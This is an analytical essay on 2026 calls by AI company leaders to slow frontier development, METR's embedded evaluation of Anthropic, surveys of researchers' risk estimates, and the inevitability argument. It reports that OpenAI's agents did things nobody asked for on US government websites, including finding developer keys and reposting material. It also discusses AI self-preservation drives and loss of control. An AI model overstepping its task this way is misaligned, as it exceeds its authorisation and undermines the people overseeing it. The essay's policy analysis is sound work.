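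Amodei also explained why he wanted a slowdown in 2026 when he had thought the idea made little sense in 2023. He argued that researchers in 2023 would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show such faults, so researchers can investigate them directly, and he believed that an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

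This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about institutions. Amodei was asking for common standards and outside evaluators three years after the signatories of the pause letter asked for much the same. By then, much more capable models were already in use.

### Who agreed to what

Huamani compared the leaders' statements a few days after the essay. They agreed on less than the phrase "calls for a slowdown" suggests.

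| | On slowing down | On how to make AI safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that progress should be slower than it could be | Promised evaluators the same access; wanted national safety requirements |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Wrote "Dario is right" | Had suggested in July that rivals review each other's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction "correct" but said the details needed work | Had proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry |
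| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | Liked the idea of evaluators; opposed control by "a handful of entities" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely | Objected to treating models as if they were people |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Rejected a coordinated slowdown | Wanted each company to ensure that its own models are safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Criticised the push to slow down | Wanted no new laws, because market forces already work |

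Musk's three-word endorsement was the shortest and did not commit xAI to anything. It doesn't contradict his July remarks about stopping AI, because slowing AI down is different from stopping it. Suleyman's position is also easy to overstate, since almost everyone in the industry, including Zuckerberg and Huang, says they want to develop advanced AI safely.

Altman offered the most support. On 12 September he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The blogger Manton Reece, who quoted him in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*, remarked that Altman and Amodei "don't agree on very much".

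Two days later Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point, writing that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it began. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Companies' earlier safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models and did not cover training. Safety cases do cover it, but a company that writes its own also decides whether the argument is good enough, unless an outsider has the power to reject it.

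Zuckerberg and Huang disagreed with Amodei about whether self-interest is enough to make a company careful. Zuckerberg argued that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and so already have reason to train their models at a safe pace. That may well work for ordinary harms, but the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only from damage it could later pay for. The damage Amodei described, such as a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, could exceed what any company is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

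Amodei blamed commercial incentives for "a race to the bottom". If he is right, a company that follows those incentives will move too fast, even if its managers sincerely care about safety.

### Trump, Xi and the critics

President Trump met President Xi Jinping of China later that month and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump nevertheless thought the fears were overblown. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way.

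Amodei would give up some of the American lead for the sake of safety, whereas Trump wants to preserve it. Which position a person takes depends not just on the size of the lead but also on how dangerous they think fast development is compared with a narrower lead.

Even so, the agreement with Xi was a small start on Amodei's third step. In November Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials who use it may get some practice in reporting accidents honestly to each other, which any later agreement would need, though the hotline does not limit what either country may build.

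Other critics objected to who was making the proposal. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but asked why anyone should expect the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), on the strength of a possible $30 trillion market. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

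Delaying the sale would have been a costly signal of sincerity, but it might not have slowed research, since Anthropic could have raised money privately instead. Karpf's point about banks is stronger. Supervisors inside a bank have influence because a government can punish the bank for ignoring them, and Amodei's evaluators had no such backing.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

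### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

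The promise was less of a departure than it looked, because METR's staff had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates METR's first large project there from 12 August to 29 October. The staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

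The results, published on 5 November, are a fair test of what this kind of access can achieve. One of the two reports, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But it called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Having an outsider publish this was embarrassing for Anthropic, and it counts against the suspicion that METR is too friendly with the company to criticise it.

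The other report contains better evidence for the sceptics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That explanation is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but a company guarding trade secrets would give it too. Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, but readers have to take many of them on trust.

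### How fast development was going

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of earlier progress in one year. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models.

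METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted METR's further conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that bottlenecks might still appear.

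OpenAI showed a similar pattern. In November the company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

The figures mostly cover the months before the September statements, so they don't show that the companies sped up after calling for a slowdown. A company that began to hold back in mid-September would hardly have changed its average over ten or twelve months. The figures do show how fast the companies were moving before any slowdown. A company that had doubled its 2025 pace could cut it by a third and still be moving a third faster than in 2025.

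### OpenAI stops training again

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was to pause the training of its latest models, less than two weeks after Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. The pause came within hours of the company's disclosure on 25 September that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents, while searching US government websites, had done things nobody had asked them to do. In one, agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, though Condon reported that they gathered only public information. In another, they posted freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

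It was OpenAI's second such halt in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to need further pauses as AI developed.

OpenAI stopped training twice without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although stopping leaves expensive computers underused and gives rivals time to catch up. That is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the inevitability argument, that competition makes restraint by one company impossible. But both halts followed incidents that had become public or were about to, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as much as the world. Stopping after each accident also differs from pacing, which is supposed to give people enough time to find faults before they cause accidents.

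The episode is limited evidence about warnings in general. Nobody can test whether Amodei and Altman would have spoken if Coxon had not resigned, or if the July break-ins had not happened. The companies that made the largest promises were also among the leaders of the race, and a company that is behind may respond differently. The episode does show that fierce rivals can publicly back slower development within days of one another, and that a leading company can stop training for a time, as at least one of them did.

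### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei returned to the subject with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called a pause infeasible but proposed an outline for legislation. It has five parts:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
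- Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
- A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government can block models that reach certain levels of capability if safety and security have not kept up.

Amodei wanted the blocking power to cover training and internal use as well as commercial release, an important change from his June proposals, which dealt only with release. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. These positions count against the view that he wanted lenient rules that favoured Anthropic.

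The waiting period targets the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as it exists. People would have some weeks to study each model before it influenced the next. Anthropic adopted a version of the rule at once, but for 14 days rather than 60 or more. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Amodei said that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

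These were Anthropic's first definite commitments about time, and they can be compared with an estimate of what they achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran them through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. The median results were:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
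|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week postponement was the least effective. In Lifland's model, it delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, so the company begins training with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

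Lifland said such estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for waiting periods assume that a company applies the rule to every small improvement in its models. His group also favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has no reason to flatter Amodei. Still, the ranking seems right, because a rule that interrupts the loop between one model and the next should have more effect than a single late start.

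Lifland supported most of the five proposals but disagreed with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, so it would require a deal with China. He also preferred to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because officials who want to block a dangerous model have to judge whether its safety is adequate, and he doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough for them to avoid disputed decisions.

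Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to Amodei's hope of starting a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices. Amodei concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replied that rivals who copy Anthropic's safety practices will copy its speed too. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, AI development will speed up without becoming safe enough.

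Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a shorter post on the same day. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far ahead of people it should get. Altman and Brockman's limits would restrain a company only when its models approach superintelligence, whereas Anthropic's 14 days apply to the next frontier model it trains.

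## How much a warning proves: motives and surveys of AI researchers

Most people cannot check for themselves whether AI might escape human control, so they have to rely on testimony and judge the people who give it. A warning deserves more weight if the speaker has inside knowledge, loses something by speaking, or independently reached the same view as others. It deserves less if the speaker profits from being believed, if listeners hear only from those who chose to speak, or if the people giving warnings all know one another.

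Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much a warning proves. Suppose insiders would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it is not. A warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so a listener should double their prior odds of danger. Someone who started at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, should move to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 2%, and someone who started at 50% should move to about 67%.

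Insiders' silence would also be evidence. On the same numbers, they stay quiet with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not, so silence should lower the first listener's estimated probability of danger from 10% to less than 4%. If people think warnings are worthless because insiders would give them whether or not the danger was real, they also can't take comfort when insiders say nothing.

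A financial motive raises the 0.4 chance of a warning if AI is safe, because someone who profits from alarm may sound the alarm even then. If that chance reaches 0.8, the same as if AI is dangerous, the listener learns nothing from the warning. The warning still isn't evidence of safety, though some critics of the industry seem to assume it is.

Warnings are rarer but stronger evidence when speakers must give something up to make them. Suppose the probability that a researcher would give up a fortune to speak out is 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not. A listener who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should raise that estimate to 53% after hearing such a warning. The nearest real case is Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. However, the 0.02 has to include researchers who are sincere but wrong, and the true figure may be higher.

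A second independent warning of the ordinary kind would double the listener's odds again, raising the probability to 31%. But few of the warnings in this history are independent. The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a handful of companies, and OpenAI helped shape the wording. Two days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine AI experts who were warning about AI, several of them prompted by his posts. Although the timing of their warnings was linked, they may have formed their views separately, so together they should count as more than one witness but far fewer than nine.

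A warning can be almost worthless as evidence if we hear only from the people who are alarmed. If 1,000 people work on frontier AI, and each has a 1% chance of raising the alarm even in a safe world, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99.99%. One insider's resignation in fear therefore proves very little. The share of insiders who are afraid matters much more, which is why surveys are useful.

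### Marketing and regulatory capture

One common charge is that warnings help AI companies attract investors, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. *Nature*'s editors wrote in June 2023 that the idea of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). The other common charge, which Sacks made in September 2026, is regulatory capture, in which big companies frighten governments into passing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

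*Nature*'s editors thought talk of doom held regulation back, while Sacks thought companies were using it to bring regulation about. Each charge may fit some company at some time. In 2023, for instance, Altman asked for licensing, and in 2025 he opposed government approval of new models. But a critic who is willing to make either charge can explain anything a company says about regulation, so the company's statements can't count as evidence for either one.

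The charge that the warnings were marketing was most plausible in the weeks before Anthropic's planned share sale, but Coxon denied it. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a thread that Zeteo reproduced, adding that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the public statements understate what insiders believe. Outsiders can't check his account of private conversations, though Hubinger and Benton, who had less to gain by embarrassing their employer, broadly supported it.

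Marketing also can't explain warnings from people with no AI product to sell. Turing and Wiener gave theirs before the industry existed, and Bengio and Russell are professors. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People outside the companies have interests too, since campaign groups need donations and AI safety researchers win grants more easily when the danger looks large. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a frontier company, but they may matter just as much to the people who receive them.

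The best way to test the charge of regulatory capture is to look at the rules a company asks for. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would want rules that cost them much more than they cost it. Amodei's June 2026 proposal exempted models below a computing threshold, so it would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. The proposal could still protect those companies, because a newcomer would start to bear the costs just as it became a serious competitor. Even proof of a selfish motive would not settle whether the rule was a good one.

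### Interests in playing the danger down

People who dismiss the warnings also have motives. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). He has staked his technology policy on beating China, which gives him an obvious reason to think the danger is exaggerated. The Treasury's position was that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone can believe that and also believe the danger is grave, so it shouldn't count as testimony that AI is safe.

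Huang's company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. He would probably object to a slowdown whether or not AI is dangerous, so his objection is about as weak as evidence as a sales pitch from Anthropic would be. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence, such as an executive's admission that the company's own models are out of control, or a safety researcher's conclusion that the problem is easier than expected.

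There is some evidence that employment shapes opinion more widely. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* and found that those who worked for firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Self-interest could explain this, but so could closer knowledge of what the systems can do, or the kind of person who chooses to work in industry.

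### What surveys of researchers found

The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and answers its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In October 2025 she still described the 2024 results as "coming soon", so the figures people quote are from 2023, before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a larger survey with a different approach. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned a much smaller group to find out why experts disagree.

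| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2023 | June and July 2024 | Published 2025 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues | 99,516 authors of AI papers | 1,090 people, mostly authors from one leading conference |
| Answers | 2,778 (about 15%) | 4,260 (about 4%) | 111 (about 10%) |
| Question | Probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Agreement with nine statements about AI risk |
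| Result | Median 5% | 3% named existential risk | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The two large surveys seem to contradict each other because they asked different questions. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of human extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control", named by 4%, and "disempowerment", named by 1%, as separate worries. Even combined, the three categories total less than the 10.6% who worried most about malicious use. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

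In the 2023 survey, optimism and fear often went together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

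The usual objection to these surveys is that worried people were more likely to take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that researchers who see little risk may never have opened the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, opened it but declined to answer because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

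Grace has good replies. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and about 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. The strongest reply is that people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the survey would have answered zero, about half of those who responded, some 1,400 published AI researchers, put the risk at 5% or more.

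The wording of the question is a bigger problem. AI Impacts gave different versions to randomly chosen groups. The median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by any advance in AI, but 10% when the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. The respondents evidently didn't have settled estimates. Grace also concedes that many of them may have had disasters short of extinction in mind, so reporting the result as a 5% chance that everyone dies is misleading.

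Who is asked can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question before hearing the speakers. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Surveys that seek well-informed respondents have a milder form of the same selection problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, admitted only people with relevant experience and recruited some of them through colleagues' nominations. This brings in knowledgeable people, but also people who have already decided that the risks are worth devoting a career to.

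More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold this policy preference because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, without expecting extinction.

### Two pictures of AI

Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation.

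The consensus that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is weaker than it sounds. Although 77% agreed with that statement (Field's summary gives 78%), 43% in the same survey agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. Many respondents apparently think both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that others exaggerate them.

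Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

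That may be partly true, but the evidence is thin. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, chosen at random from four. Their views hardly changed, even when the passage was Russell's clear statement of the case for concern, although reading one passage is a poor test of what reading the wider literature would do.

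On a five-point scale, safety researchers and academics gave similar average answers on whether advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives (3.7 and 3.4). They differed much more on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (1.3 and 2.9). The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so this is at most a hint that the two groups may disagree less about what drives AI will have than about whether people could stop it.

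### What a p(doom) can support

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual p(doom) estimates ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist. Part of the gap comes from people answering different questions. The list gives Christiano's figure as 46%, but in his 2023 blog post, that was the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%. A reader who sees only one of these figures may badly misunderstand his view.

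That list gives Hinton's figure as 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%. He has explained that his own impression is above 50%, but he lowers it because people he respects disagree. Averaging a figure lowered this way with his colleagues' figures counts their opinions twice.

Other differences reflect real disagreement about whether companies will keep racing or governments will step in after a serious accident. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to know whose judgement to trust. New evidence can also change a person's estimate a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. Agreement can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 AI language models were given the 2023 survey question,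 their answer was 10%. The models had learned from much the same human writing, so their answer adds almost nothing to the human estimates.

These numbers are therefore guesses, and it makes little sense to treat them as measurements in a cost-benefit calculation. They can still refute the claim that nobody who understands AI is worried. Grace also argues in their defence that governments that rush or restrain a technology are acting on a guess about the future anyway, and that an explicit guess from informed people is usually better than an unstated one.

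### How strong the evidence must be

*Nature* titled a 2023 editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors considered "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and wanted serious discussion of "actual risks". They argued partly that doomsday talk draws attention away from present harms, a claim about audiences that experiments can test. The rest of their argument was that existential risk was speculative and lacked the evidence to justify its place in the debate.

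Price replied that the editors had the burden of proof backwards. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is so much worse. Anyone who wants to dismiss a risk of extinction must therefore be extremely sure that it is negligible, and Price saw no sign that *Nature* had the expertise to be that sure.

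Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price concedes that the engineers who warned about the seals had designed them, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear.

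He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even if a reader distrusts the surveys' median of 5% and divides it by a hundred, the remaining risk is 5,000 times that limit.

One objection to this reasoning is that if tiny probabilities of vast harm always take priority, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on those numbers being roughly right, which a 2023 study discussed by AI Impacts puts in doubt. People who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower. A reduction that large would bring 5% down to about Price's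 threshold. Grace notes that nobody has repeated the result, and doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something so small.

Price's argument is a strong case for giving the risk attention, which takes few resources. O'Donovan and colleagues, who want policymakers to concentrate on harms already of public concern rather than "speculating on future potential risks", show that few researchers rank extinction first, but that doesn't make it safe to ignore. The argument is a weaker case for any particular remedy. Halting AI development could also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying medical research, and a government that shut down an industry on a 1-in-10-million chance would be making a mistake. Even a very small chance of disaster can justify studying a danger, but whether to pause development depends on how much harm the pause would do and whether it would work.

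## The inevitability argument, premise by premise

A pause is worth its costs only if it works, and people who make the inevitability argument think it can't. They usually put the argument in a sentence or two, which hides how much they assume. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI is so valuable that anyone who can build it will want to.
2. Many parties can build it, or soon will be able to.
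3. If one party holds back, another will build it almost as soon.
4. The other party will be less careful.
5. People should judge a choice only by the difference it makes to what happens.
6. So it is useless for one party to hold back, and probably harmful.

The claims about value, rivals, timing and care are empirical, though calling someone "careful" also requires judging which risks matter. The claim about how people should judge a choice is moral, and people who use the argument rarely state it. Without it, a company could accept all the empirical claims and still refuse to take part.

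The argument concerns one party at a time, so it doesn't show that the parties can't agree to hold back together.

### From double inventions to the "tech tree"

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus. They concluded that once a society has the knowledge needed for an invention and a use for it, someone will probably invent it.

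In his 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner also argued that technologies arrive in a fairly fixed order. His view is close to technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong form of determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Heilbroner's version was milder. He thought technology drives history most strongly when markets have freed technical change and the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. If he was right, people can reduce technology's influence on history by building better institutions.

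The computer scientist Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument in 1993, arguing that superintelligent machines offered so much that people would do anything to be first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is more cautious. He proposed that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. He did not say when this would happen or who would do it.

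Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish writers who treat an AI transformation of society as certain from those who, like Bostrom, think it likely if certain conditions hold. They argue that people on all sides disagree less about engineering than about how history works. An early example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 used the doubling rate of coal output to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His forecast looks more plausible in 2026 than it did for most of the last century, but coal output was weak evidence for it.

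Altman used the idea as a reason to act. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. OpenAI launched that December. Four years later Altman told The New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible." The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted this in a Guardian column, carried in QOSHE's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), and replied that technology results from deliberate human choices.

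The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, make the boldest claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, to a first approximation. They describe a "tech tree" in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. They cite cases of independent invention as evidence. Two men on different continents discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, tax bureaucracies and a concept of zero. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable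 once humanity had the transistor, or arguably once it controlled fire.

When two people independently invent the same thing, that is good evidence that the invention didn't depend on either of them, as is usually the case. It is weaker evidence that people will build whatever is possible, because a list of things invented twice leaves out everything that nobody invented. Bell and Gray also both wanted the patent, and neither feared that the telephone might kill everyone, so their rivalry shows little about how people behave when they have that fear.

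### Who will want to build it

Barnett and colleagues think AI is especially hard to restrain because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refuses AI will quickly fall behind. Amodei estimates that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. He says so great a prize makes it hard for civilisation to impose any restraint, a problem he calls "the trap".

Katja Grace questioned this reasoning in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, arguing that a technology that will probably kill its makers is not valuable to them, whatever it might earn first. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) gives a similar answer to people who compare superintelligence to a trillion-dollar bill lying on the ground. He expects that superintelligence would make the economy grow explosively, but that humans would lose control and get none of the benefit.

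Defenders of the argument can reply that few of the people building AI expect it to kill them. Development will go ahead if just one capable party is optimistic enough, and the more parties there are, the more likely it is that one of them underestimates the danger. This is a good reply, but it makes the desire to build AI depend on what people believe about the risk, and warnings could change those beliefs.

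Laws can change the incentives too. Karpf argues that emerging technologies follow the money, and that regulations reward some uses and punish others. Barnett and colleagues answer that restraint works only where a substitute exists. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. They explain human cloning, an apparent exception, by saying that it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. The rule is sensible, but they framed it around exceptions they already knew about, so a fair test needs cases they did not choose.

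Some critics would rather steer AI than stop it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy: powerful AI that leaves people with a role. Barnett and colleagues think such tools will lose out to full automation. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that full automation would cost less, but the cheapest method isn't always adopted. Many countries ban child labour, for instance.

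### How many parties can build it

Borretti makes his best point when he asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. The same few researchers move between companies and take their methods with them.

Two is too low, since it leaves out Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies. But even ten would be very few compared with the number of people who could have built a telephone in 1876. Altman's 2015 email is further evidence that the number is small, because he expected to recruit many of the "top ~50" people in the field. If 50 people matter that much, the technology depends heavily on what they choose to do.

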